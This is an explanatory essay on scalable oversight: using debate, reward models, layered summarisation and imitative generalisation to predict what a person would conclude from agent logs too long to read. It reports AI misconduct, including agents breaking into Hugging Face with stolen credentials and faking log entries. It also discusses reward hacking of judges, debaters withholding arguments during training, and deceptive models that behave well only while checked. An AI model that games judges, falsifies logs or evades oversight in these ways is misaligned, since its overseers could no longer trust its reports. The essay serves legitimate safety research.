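# Training models to predict human judgements over contexts too large for a human to read, using debate

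## What is to be predicted, and why human labels run out

Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two models argue in front of a judge, and each earns reward when the judge sides with it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method, partly for questions about things too big to show to a human, such as the whole internet. AI agents now write logs of their own work that are also too long for a person to read. If debate works, it could train a model to predict what a person would conclude from text they will never have time to read.

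Suppose an AI agent has run the website and accounts of a small mail-order business for two months, leaving 3 million words of logs that contain its commands, the replies, its emails and its notes to itself. The owner wants to know whether the agent did anything they would object to. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute and fiction at about 260. At 250 words a minute, which is optimistic for server logs, reading the logs once would take 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours. That is five full working weeks for one answer, so a training set of a thousand such answers would take one reader about a century.

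Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 agent transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They gave most of the reading to other AI agents, whose work they found unreliable. They believed that a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors. Nobody had the time to produce that researcher's answer, so one would like a model to predict it.

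### How models learn from human judgements

The usual way to teach a model human judgement is to train it on labels. A label is a person's answer about one example, such as that a photograph shows a cat or that one summary is better than another. With enough labels, a model learns to give the answer a person would have given, including on examples nobody has looked at.

People produce labels slowly, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a small number of labels could be enough to train systems that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. People watched two clips of a system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks. The system then trained by reinforcement learning, which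 tries out behaviour and makes whatever earned a high reward more likely, using the reward model's predictions as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, which took them between 30 minutes and five hours.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns a pair of scores into a prediction about people:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

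Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to prefer either answer, and a two-point lead for A means that they should prefer A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) over all the comparisons. Only these choices tie the score to quality, so if people tend to choose badly, the best-fitting score predicts their bad choices.

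*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe for language models in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model against the reward model. The method, usually called RLHF, is now one part of a longer process. Developers can reward correct answers directly where a program can check them, as in much of mathematics and coding, but no program can check what the owner of the mail-order business would object to.

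### The step that breaks

In the log case, a person has to compare two answers. One is that the agent did nothing the owner would mind, and the other is that in week three it copied the customer list to an outside server. Someone who has not read the logs cannot tell which answer is better. Training still continues, so the reward model learns which answers sound right to such people, and reinforcement learning makes those answers more frequent. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. Here, a calm, well-organised all-clear would probably earn a high reward even if the agent had copied the list.

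Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by what a human can contribute. On the easiest tasks, a person can show the model what to do. On harder ones, a person cannot do the task but can recognise a good result, which is enough for RLHF. On the hardest, a person can do neither. The owner's question belongs in this last group because the logs are too long for a person to read, even if nothing in them is hard to understand.

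OpenAI researchers Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran into the same obstacle with novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A labeller needed over 12 hours on average to read one book and more than an hour to summarise it. In the time it took to collect 100,000 labels on smaller pieces of the task, labellers could have covered at most 2,000 whole books. The researchers therefore cut each book into sections, had a model summarise the sections and then the summaries, and asked people to judge one such step at a time. About 5% of the book summaries matched human ones in quality, and many left out important details. Such omissions are a minor flaw in a plot summary, but they could lead to a wrong answer to the owner's question, since a summary of summaries can easily lose a single line about a customer list.

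With agent logs, human labelling becomes impractical well before 3 million words. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 65,100 tokens, perhaps three hours' reading. Reading them end to end without guidance was too slow, so Claude Opus 4.6 first marked suspicious regions for the annotators. The same model drafted the annotations for *Failure as a Process* (2026), because 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps would have cost too much to annotate by hand alone. People made the final decisions in both projects.

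A model can also supply the label outright, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). By Lambert's figures, a human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI preference costs less than a cent. At $25 an hour, a human label that takes 200 hours costs $5,000. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Averaging over many labels removes noise but not bias, and reinforcement learning will push a model towards whatever the bias favours.

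In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, one of the agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocuous description, and the AI agent that wrote up the episode did not clearly say that this was deceptive. METR found that the analyzing model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent in the transcript. A predictor trained on such labels would learn to be lenient in the same way.

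### Quick opinion, informed judgement and truth

The target is the informed judgement, which is what a given human would conclude after reading the whole context with enough time. The context is all the text or data on which the question depends. A quick opinion is what the same human says now, after looking at a small part of the context. Both the informed judgement and the quick opinion can differ from the truth.

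In the mail-order case, the owner skims the agent's closing report and a few pages from the middle, sees orders going out and bills paid, and says that all is well. After 200 hours of reading, the owner would reach the line in week three where the customer list goes to an outside server, and would object. Even this informed judgement can be wrong. Suppose the server belongs to the company that keeps the owner's backups, under an address that the logs never explain, and the copy was routine. Then there was nothing to object to, and the owner's quick opinion was right by luck. A model that predicts informed judgements well should still answer that the owner would object.

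Logs can also be false. METR estimated that in over 7% of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case, agents had faked entries so that the log showed a different command from the one that ran. The fakes investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but a more skilful one could mislead even a person who read every word.

The definition refers to "a given human" because people disagree even when given the same material. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science graduate students reviewed the complete histories of failed agent runs and named the role and the step responsible for each failure. When two students annotated the same run, they agreed on the role in 66.1% of pairs and on the exact step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. If each failure has one root cause, at least one student in each of these pairs was wrong despite having the whole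 record. Annotators agreed much more in *Failure as a Process*, but both annotators there started from the same machine-written draft, which may account for some of the agreement.

A more ambitious target than the owner's informed judgement is reflective equilibrium, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) takes from philosophy. It is roughly the answer people would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, could think for as long as they liked, and had help avoiding their own biases. The informed judgement assumes only that the owner has the logs and the time to read them. The owner's blind spots remain, so the target includes human error. But we can measure it, at least on smaller contexts, by paying somebody to read them. And where the question concerns the owner's own wishes, it is hard to name a better authority than the owner who has read everything.

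### The rules of debate

Debate tries to do without the 200 hours. In the simplest version, from Irving and colleagues, the game goes like this:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript, meaning everything the debaters said, and picks a winner.
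5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each one trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

After training there is no need to hold the debate at all. The model just states its answer.

The debaters may show the judge small parts of a context that is too large for anyone to read. In the mail-order case, the first debater says that the agent did nothing objectionable. The second says that the agent copied the customer list in week three, and quotes the line. The first replies that the list held only test records with invented names. The second quotes three rows from the list alongside three real orders with the same names and addresses. By then the owner has read a few hundred of the 3 million words and can give a verdict.

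A 1,000-word debate transcript takes four minutes to read, so the time needed for one informed judgement would cover 3,000 verdicts on debates. Reinforcement learning can easily use more verdicts than that, so a judge model stands in for the human judge. This is a reward model under another name, ideally trained to predict human verdicts. Irving and colleagues argued that it can be less capable than the debaters, on the assumption that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, and that people can test it by judging some of the same debates themselves. This test matters because human and model judges can respond differently to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared the two and found the difference its title describes.

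Debate makes labelling feasible by changing what people label. They judge a short debate transcript instead of checking an answer against 3 million words, and the reward depends only on their verdict. That verdict may still differ from the one the same person would reach after reading everything, because the debaters chose which passages the person saw.

Experimenters usually test whether the opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer, the judge may question it, and nobody opposes it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the setup to Michael and colleagues in 2023 and notes that everyday chatbot use has the same structure, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In many experiments the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A consultant assigned to defend the mail-order agent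 could answer every question with accurate quotations about parcels and invoices, and the owner would have no reason to ask about week three. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds a simpler comparison, in which the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer.

This problem is part of scalable oversight, the search for methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Much of that literature concerns an overseer who is less intelligent than the system. The owner of the logs may be intelligent enough to judge them but lack the time to read them. This case is easier to study today because experimenters can let the debaters read a text and hide it from the judge.

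The case for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This might be true of the logs, because a debater who maintains that the agent did nothing wrong has to defend that against all 3 million words, while the opponent needs to quote only one incriminating line. A false accusation is also risky if another passage clears the matter up. If Irving and colleagues are right, honest answers win more often and training favours them. But debate cannot supply facts that the context lacks, so debaters who know only the logs would be as wrong about the backup server as the owner who had read them all.

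Irving and colleagues called the claim empirical, since its truth may depend on the question and on who is judging. Eight years later, it is still unsettled for the cases that matter most. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports gains from training with debate, but its assessment is that with current models and rules, hacking the judge is the default outcome unless further measures restrict what the debaters can do.

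## How debate supplies the training signal

For the mail-order logs, two debaters, usually copies of the same model, read all 3 million words, state their answers and argue before a judge who sees only the transcript of the debate. The judge picks a winner, who receives a reward, and the loser receives an equal penalty. Reinforcement learning then makes the model slightly more likely to write what the winner wrote and slightly less likely to write what the loser wrote. Training repeats this process many thousands of times.

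Training a model against itself in this way is called self-play, and it had already produced superhuman players of Go and chess. Irving and colleagues saw a practical advantage in self-play because each debater faces an opponent about as strong as itself, so the task gets harder as the model improves. Training aims at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could win more often by changing only its own strategy. If lies are easier to refute than to tell, both debaters should open with the honest answer at that equilibrium.

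In the simplest algorithm, the size of each adjustment follows this rule:

change in the model's weights ∝ reward × gradient of log P(what the debater wrote | question, logs, transcript so far)

The training signal applies to what the debater wrote, including its opening answer. Nobody tells the model which answer was right, but it gives an answer less often if it keeps losing debates with it, and it learns to open with answers it can defend. After training, the owner needs only the opening answer.

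Some versions keep the debate going after training. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the second model still checks each answer for flaws, without human involvement, and users trust the answer if it finds none. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes continuing debate training while the model is in use, so that its honesty does not drift. Its argument covers only settings that can tolerate a small share of wrong answers. The owner needs one answer about one set of logs, so it might be worth running the debate on that answer as well.

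### Debaters, judge model and answerer

The scheme involves three predictors, and each learns from something different:

| Predictor | What it sees | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | The question, the whole context and the transcript so far | Verdicts on its own debates |
| Judge model | The question and the transcript | A sample of human verdicts on transcripts |
| Answerer | The question and the whole context | Verdicts on the debates that its answers opened |

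In the original design, the answerer is the debater, stopped after its first move. Experimenters often assign the answers instead, so that one debater always has to defend a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned answers to human debaters, but in their plan for training models, the debater comes up with its own answer. If developers assigned answers during training too, they would have to train a separate answerer, for example on the answers that won.

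None of the three learns directly from informed judgements. The debater learns which arguments persuade the judge, the judge model learns to predict people's judgements after they read a transcript, and the answerer learns which answers hold up in debate. The result predicts the owner's informed judgement only if people who read a good debate tend to reach the conclusion they would have reached from the whole context.

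Michael and colleagues' training plan begins with hard questions whose answers are known. Skilled human judges who are not experts in the subject decide debates on these questions and regularly get feedback on how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Their verdicts train the judge model, which then decides the debates in self-play. People keep supplying new verdicts as the debaters improve and the subjects change.

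The judge model could learn to predict the known answers, the human judges' probabilities or a mixture. This choice matters for the owner's question because nobody has an answer key to what the owner would mind. Michael and colleagues also warn that a judge model may already know the answer from its earlier training, so it could predict the right verdict without relying on the debate, and the debaters would learn little. This is less likely with private logs, but a judge model might still learn a shortcut, such as assuming that accusations are usually true.

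The amount of human labelling depends on how many verdicts the judge model needs, not on the length of the logs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the debaters must constantly anticipate human reactions, but can do so from what they learned in earlier training and in self-play, so only the judge's questions require human time. Their example is a contract drafted by a model. A misplaced comma can cost millions, yet no company could pay experts to read every draft in full just to produce training labels.

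### Why judging should need less skill

To win the argument about the customer list, a debater has to find one line among 3 million words, see why it matters and anticipate the replies, while the judge only has to understand the line when it appears. Irving and colleagues compared judging a debate to watching professionals play Go. An amateur who could not have found the moves can still count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the stronger player. In a debate, the two sides likewise follow a single disputed point until they reach something the judge can check. A judge model that needs less skill can also learn from less data.

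Checking the judge model against people takes little human time, since one person can read two hundred 1,000-word transcripts in about 13 hours. If the judge model agreed with people on 94% of them, the true rate of agreement would probably be within about three points of that.

The transcripts should come from the latest debaters, since a judge model that handled last month's arguments well may be fooled by new ones. Even then, a 6% rate of disagreement is only partly reassuring, because reinforcement learning rewards debaters for arguments that fool the judge model and will tend to make those arguments more common. Developers would need to repeat the check throughout training and examine the disagreements closely.

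Agreement with people on debate transcripts also doesn't show that those people were right to be convinced. Checking that requires someone to read a whole context. A 20,000-word log takes 80 minutes to read, so experimenters could have one group read such logs in full and another read only the debates, then compare the groups' conclusions. There is no comparably quick way to learn whether the result still holds at 3 million words.

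### Quotations that cannot be faked

Irving and colleagues require that when debaters show the judge small parts of a large context, what they reveal "cannot be a lie". Two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin.

If the debaters could make up passages, training would reward whoever forged more convincingly. For example, one debater might quote the command that copied the customer list, and the other might reply with a made-up email in which the owner approved the copying. If the first then called the email a forgery and the second called the first a liar, the owner could only decide between them by style.

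A simple program can check debaters' quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a tool that searched the source text for the exact words of each quotation and labelled it verified if they were there and unverified if not. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used the same two labels. Michael and colleagues highlighted verified quotations in yellow and repeated them in a side panel, in story order, so that the judge could see how they fitted together.

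When Khan and colleagues ran debates without the tool, the judge, a language model, became less accurate because debaters defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was most accurate when debaters could quote but not argue. Even with the labels, model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. Deleting these quotations before the judge sees them would be safer.

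An exact match proves that the quoted words are in the logs, but not that they are true. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case faked entries in their own logs. A match also doesn't show who wrote the words, so an agent could leave itself a note claiming that the owner had approved something. The program could make this harder by attaching the time and sender to each quotation, instead of leaving that to the debaters.

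A genuine passage can also mislead when the debater leaves out the lines around it. The program cannot detect this, but the opponent can quote those lines in reply.

### A debate about the customer list

Debater A answers that the agent did nothing the owner would object to. Debater B answers that in week three the agent copied the customer list to an outside server, and quotes the command. A replies that the owner had approved this, and quotes the owner's email from the day before: "Yes, send them the whole folder." The email is real, and the program marks it as verified.

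B then quotes the message the owner was answering, in which the agent asked whether to send the printer the folder of product photos. A says the customer list was also in that folder. B quotes the folder's contents, which are 212 images and nothing else, and the debate reaches its word limit.

The judge model now puts the probability that B is right at 95%. A zero-sum rule sets each debater's reward at 2p − 1, where p is the probability the judge gives its answer, so B receives +0.90 and A receives −0.90. Given these logs again, the debater model will be a little less likely to answer that all was well or to quote that email without the question it answered.

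Michael and colleagues scored their human debaters differently, by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. Under that rule, B would score −0.07 and A −4.32, so a debater loses heavily by defending an answer that the judge ends up finding almost impossible. The two scores no longer cancel out, but each debater still does better as the judge moves towards its side.

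If the debate had ended with the owner's email, the judge model might have given B's answer a probability of only 30%. A would have earned +0.40 for a misleading quotation, and training would have encouraged more such quotations. Michael and colleagues therefore recommend that debaters always have to account for another turn in which the opponent can reply.

### Extrapolating from quick judgements

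One way to predict informed judgements without debate is to collect many quick opinions and a few careful ones, and train a model to learn how the two are related. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), with about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people.

Participants gave the probability that a statement was true and could then revise it twice. Some statements compared quantities, such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg". For these, participants had 15 seconds, then another 60, then another 180. Other statements were claims by American politicians. Participants could research these online, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

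The algorithms had to predict a particular person's final answer. In the hardest version, the researchers hid the final answers for 97% of the pairs of person and question used in training. They measured the error as the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual probability, so lower is better:

| Method | Comparing quantities | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
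| Best method, all final answers in the training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best method, 97% of final answers hidden | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Predict full confidence in the true answer | 0.216 | 0.242 |

On political claims, the best method was only slightly better than always predicting 50%. The last row shows that the truth can be a poor prediction of what a person will say. People were often unsure or wrong, so always predicting that they would be certain of the correct answer did far worse than always predicting 50%.

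Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was probably not a good test of the idea. People's quick and slow answers were too similar, and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. The dataset also had fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the algorithms to learn which ones people find hard. Current language models understand the questions much better, so at least that last problem is probably smaller now.

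The logs pose a more basic difficulty, because the owner who skims them has not seen the line in week three. Someone who thinks about the whale for 15 seconds has at least seen the whole question and only needs more time to think. Two sets of logs, one with the copied list and one without, could leave the owner with the same quick opinion. No method could then distinguish the two sets using only that opinion, so some model has to read the logs.

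### Summarising in layers

Layered summaries, which Wu and colleagues tried on novels, at least start from the whole text. Their model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Each round of summarizing shortened the text to between a tenth and a fifth of its length, and the model saw each piece along with summaries of what came before it.

Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they compared pairs of the model's summaries, which was about three times as fast as writing them, and RLHF trained the model on these preferences. Labellers judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which might be a page of the novel or a string of earlier summaries, so they didn't need to know the book.

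For the final test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Two labellers read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the model's summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. About 5% of the model's summaries received a 6, which matched human quality, and more than 15% received a 5, but the model's average was still well below that of the human summaries.

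Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any single step, because errors from each layer carried over into the next. Training on all the layers did not fix this. A model trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as one trained on all the steps.

Some of the errors came from the method itself. The model reported a marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* where a man was asking the heroine to dance. It saw only a passage in which he asks for her hand, not the rest of the chapter, which shows that he wants a dance. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with mysteries, where a detail becomes important only later, and with themes that build from many small hints, each too minor for a chapter summary.

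The customer list could disappear in the same way. Three layers of tenfold shortening would reduce 3 million words to 3,000. If the line about the list had an 80% chance of surviving each layer, it would reach the final summary only about half the time. Telling the summariser what the owner wants to know would help, but the line looks harmless without the email about the photos.

Researchers still summarise in layers when they have too much text from AI agents to read directly. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) began with records of about 50,000 tokens each. A model summarised each record in about 10,000 tokens, then condensed every batch of 36 summaries into one of about the same length. This reduced some 90 million tokens to 50 summaries, which Claude Opus 4.5 read to suggest how the agents' behaviour had changed during training. The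 method suits this task because a change that appears in many records can still show up when a summary omits any one detail, and researchers can test the suggestions afterwards.

*KRONE* (2026) similarly builds up summaries of computer system logs to find anomalies, mainly because short, reusable summaries make the model cheaper to run. The review *LLM4Log* (2026) notes that log summaries are useful only if they stay faithful to concrete evidence. Each layer of summary makes this faithfulness harder to check, although a patient reader can trace a doubtful claim back through the layers to the original text.

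### Letting one model read everything

A model with a long enough context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, could read the logs directly and answer. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that the windows of leading models held between 100,000 and 1 million tokens in May 2026. The logs' three million words come to about 4 million tokens, so the largest of these windows would hold only a quarter of the logs.

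Models also answer questions less accurately as the text gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 11 models on collections of documents and found that their accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. Accuracy fell most on questions that required combining information from several documents, where one large Qwen model dropped from 93% to 61%. At 200,000 tokens, another model made up answers to nearly three-quarters of the questions about things that were not in the documents. This is a concern when a model has to judge whether an agent did something wrong.

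Newer models show the same weakness. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers. All three became less accurate beyond 16,000 tokens on one set of tests, and they made the least use of evidence near the middle of the text. Week three of the owner's eight weeks of logs is fairly close to the middle, so models may make less use of evidence from that week.

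One cause may be that models reason less when their input is longer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested models on maths problems in different settings, including one with a long input. The models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens for the same problems, and scores on a set of olympiad-style problems fell by 9% to 15%.

But length is only part of the difficulty. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tested models on material from everyday life and found that the main challenge was organising noisy, fragmented information. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested models on adding up information from many records. Models that read the records directly got between 28% and 43% right, and asking them to reason step by step made no consistent difference. They did better when a program first reduced the records to a running tally. That works when one knows in advance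 what to count, but the owner does not know this.

Context windows will probably grow and models will probably get better at reading them, but developers will still need a training signal. They could train a model on human labels for logs of 20,000 words and hope that it judges 3 million words in the same way. But those labels cannot teach it to connect two events a million words apart, and nobody would notice if it failed. If people rewarded its answers about longer logs without reading the logs, they would again be rewarding whatever sounds right.

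The debaters still have to get through the same logs, and they may have to search them, take notes or use layered summaries to do it. Debate makes this task more forgiving, though, because a debater can miss a great deal as long as its opponent finds the line that matters. The opponent can then quote that line, so the judge reads the original words instead of a summary of them.

### What an opponent adds and what it costs

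A single reader or summariser that leaves something out loses nothing unless somebody notices. In a debate, the opponent earns its reward by noticing.

One of Michael and colleagues' consultancy sessions shows what can happen when only one side argues. The judge had to say why a spy in a science-fiction story sold weapons to two Cubans. The consultant defended the wrong answer, that the spy wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, and repeatedly cited a genuine line in which the spy tells them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge asked for evidence on the other side, suspected that some "could be being hidden here", and still chose the wrong answer. In a separate debate on the same question, the debater opposing that answer cited an invoice for ammunition, left in a stolen car, which suggested that the spy was setting the Cubans up to take the blame.

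Michael and colleagues traced 52% of judges' errors with human consultants to evidence that the judge could not get out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues saw the same problem with AI consultants, which quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided those that would have proved them wrong. If a consultant produced no contrary evidence, the judge could not tell whether it was hiding some or none existed.

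If B has read all the logs and would earn a reward for contradicting A, B's failure to do so is a reason to believe A, though a weak one if B is bad at finding evidence. In the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the most common cause was that the honest side had chosen its quotations badly.

Training with an opponent also requires more computation and human work. Two debaters who each read 4 million tokens process 8 million per debate, although one set of logs can serve for many questions. People have to keep giving verdicts for as long as the debaters keep improving, and the quotations they read must stay short. In Michael and colleagues' debates between humans, the judge saw an average of 3.5% of the story, or a little under 200 words. The same share of the owner's logs would be 105,000 words, or seven hours of reading for each verdict.

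A less obvious drawback is that training rewards both debaters for being persuasive. Researchers hope that honest arguments will be more persuasive, but every round teaches the model something about what convinces judges.

The opponent may also deliberately withhold some of what it finds. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain winning arguments during training to keep training from reinforcing them or people from learning of them. Copies of one model might all avoid the same arguments. In the owner's case, the debaters could even be copies of the agent whose logs they are reading.

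Buhl and colleagues suggest a test in which developers freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater still wins about as often, it was probably not holding back. Their case for debate depends on debaters not holding back, which they do not yet know how to guarantee.

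## When the large context is itself learned from data

In the argument over the customer list, debater B could quote everything it needed from the logs. Suppose B also claims from experience that owners usually object when an agent sends a file to a new address and leaves the transfer out of that day's notes. B learned this from records of 200,000 file transfers at other businesses, each with a page of log and the owner's reaction. No single record proves the claim, and at 300 words a record, a judge would need about 4,000 hours, or two working years, to read them all.

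Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, said in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) that debate suits explicit, step-by-step reasoning but is less suited to knowledge that amounts to a rule of thumb that has worked on past data. The debaters could argue over whether the rule held in one half of the data or the other, but they would have to go back to the data for every such claim, which Barnes thought impractical.

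*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) had proposed going through the data during training instead and putting the lessons into a form people can use. Barnes and others later called this scheme imitative generalisation. It produces a background text, Z, which debaters can quote much as they quote the logs, but nobody wrote Z, so training has to find it.

### From a human forecaster to a background text

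Christiano starts with a dataset D of questions x with known answers y, and a new set D* of questions that need answers. Here D is the 200,000 old transfers, and D* is the 5,000 transfers that the owner's agent made.

The usual approach is to train a neural network on D and run it on D*. But many different rules can fit D equally well, and which of them the network learns depends on its design and on how developers train it. Researchers call this built-in preference the network's prior, by analogy with what a person believes before seeing any data. Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. A network may learn that a picture with a lot of white in it shows a husky, and then fail on a husky standing on grass. People who had never heard of huskies would still think it likelier that the word meant a kind of dog than a kind of background. Christiano wants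 the human prior to settle such cases, and builds up to this in steps:

1. If D and D* are both small, machine learning is unnecessary. A person reads D, learns what they can from it and forecasts the answers for D*.
2. If D* is large but D is still short enough to read, the person forecasts a random sample of D*. A model learns to predict those forecasts and supplies the rest.
3. If D is too large to read, the person gets a few pages of background, Z, and takes them as given. A model, f, learns to predict what the person would forecast from x and Z, while training searches for the Z that works best on D.

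In the third step, people only have to think about one record at a time. They read the log page for one old transfer and estimate how likely the owner was to object, assuming that Z is true. Separately, they judge how plausible Z is in itself. Z might include B's rule, an explanation of why small businesses use outside servers, and estimates of how often owners object to different things. When the search is over, people use the best Z to forecast a random sample of D*, and a final model learns to predict those forecasts.

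The final model's answers approximate what a person would forecast after reading all 200,000 records. Christiano admitted that they might fall short, because someone who spent years practising on the data would improve at the task in ways that a few pages cannot convey.

### What makes one background text better than another

The search tries to find the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), summed over every (x, y) in D

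Prior(Z) is the probability that people give to Z before they see the data. f(y | x, Z) is the probability that someone who accepts Z would give to the correct answer. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a review of the idea, derives the formula from Bayes' rule, by which a hypothesis becomes more probable the better it predicted the data. If the records are independent, the winning Z is the one that a person would find most probable after considering all of D.

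Suppose Z1 is a page of general advice about file transfers. People give it a prior probability of 0.01, and with its help they give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on each record. Z2 is longer and makes many specific claims, any of which could be wrong, so people give it a prior of only 0.000001. It raises the probability of each correct answer to 0.9. In natural logarithms, the scores are:

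| | Z1 | Z2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior | −4.6 | −13.8 |
| Each record adds | −0.223 | −0.105 |
| Total after 50 records | −15.8 | −19.1 |
| Total after 100 records | −26.9 | −24.4 |

The higher score wins, so Z1 is ahead after 50 records and Z2 is ahead after 100. Z2 starts 9.2 points behind, gains about 0.118 points on Z1 with each record, and takes the lead at the 79th record.

With 200,000 records, Z2 would gain more than 23,000 points, so its low prior would hardly matter. The prior still decides between texts that predict the data about equally well, such as the two ideas about huskies. The prior also prevents Z from being a list of the correct answers. Such a list would predict D perfectly, but someone who had not seen the data would regard each entry as a coin toss, so its log prior, and therefore its total, would be about −139,000, compared with about −21,100 for Z2.

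In a comment under Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would stop f from learning facts about the data and storing them where people can't see them. Christiano replied that training rewards f for predicting what a person would say given x and Z, not for getting the answers right, so a fact about the data only helps if it is in Z, where people can see it.

Barnes raised a harder case, a Z that tells people to copy the output of a large neural network. This Z would do very well on D, but people who followed it would again be trusting a network they do not understand. Giving it a low prior may not be enough to rule it out. If copying the network improved the average log probability by only 0.01 per record, Z would gain 2,000 points over all of D, which is a larger penalty than ordinary suspicion of black boxes would justify. To be preferred, a readable text therefore has to predict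 almost as well as the network.

Finding such a text may be much harder than training the network. Christiano suggested having people propose changes to Z and training a model to imitate their proposals, so that the search explores ideas a person might have. People might also find it easier to estimate the relative plausibility of two texts than the probability of either one. Z can also express uncertainty, for example by giving the share of owners who object as between 20% and 30%. The first term of the formula then measures how far Z departs from what people believed beforehand.

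### Does sampling from the new questions solve the problem?

The final model learns from a random sample of D*, the same set of transfers on which the owner will use it. Christiano argued that in this setup people generalize from the old data to the new, and the network only has to interpolate between their forecasts. A commenter, ESRogs, asked whether the same problem would recur in the model that predicts people, since that model also has a strange prior. Christiano answered that neural networks do well when developers can draw as many training examples as they like from the same set of questions the networks will face.

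Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that this was enough. If people answer 1,000 questions and the model then answers 10,000 more from the same pool, a model that gives a catastrophic answer at random, once in 10,000 times on average, has a 90% chance of giving none during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that sampling only limits how bad the answers are on average, and that failures too rare to appear in training need another remedy. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agreed with Kokotajlo and noted that a deceptive model could misbehave in a small percentage of cases.

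Christiano defended the scheme by arguing that without it, developers could not even start on the rare failures, because they would not know which answers about D* were good. With Z, people can at least work out the right answer to any given question. This is a real gain, but the owner of the mail-order business cares about one transfer out of 5,000, the one involving the customer list. A model that was wrong only about that transfer would still have excellent average accuracy.

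Random sampling also assumes that the model cannot distinguish training from use. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a model might track the date or detect when nobody can modify it any longer. It could then behave well only while people are checking.

### A library that nobody can read

A few pages cannot hold everything that a network learns from 200,000 records, let alone from the billions that Christiano had in mind. Christiano therefore lets Z grow into a library of books about important facts and useful rules of thumb, and uses debate to make predictions from it. Two models argue over what to predict about x if everything in Z is true. They cite small parts of Z, and the judge does not need to understand the rest.

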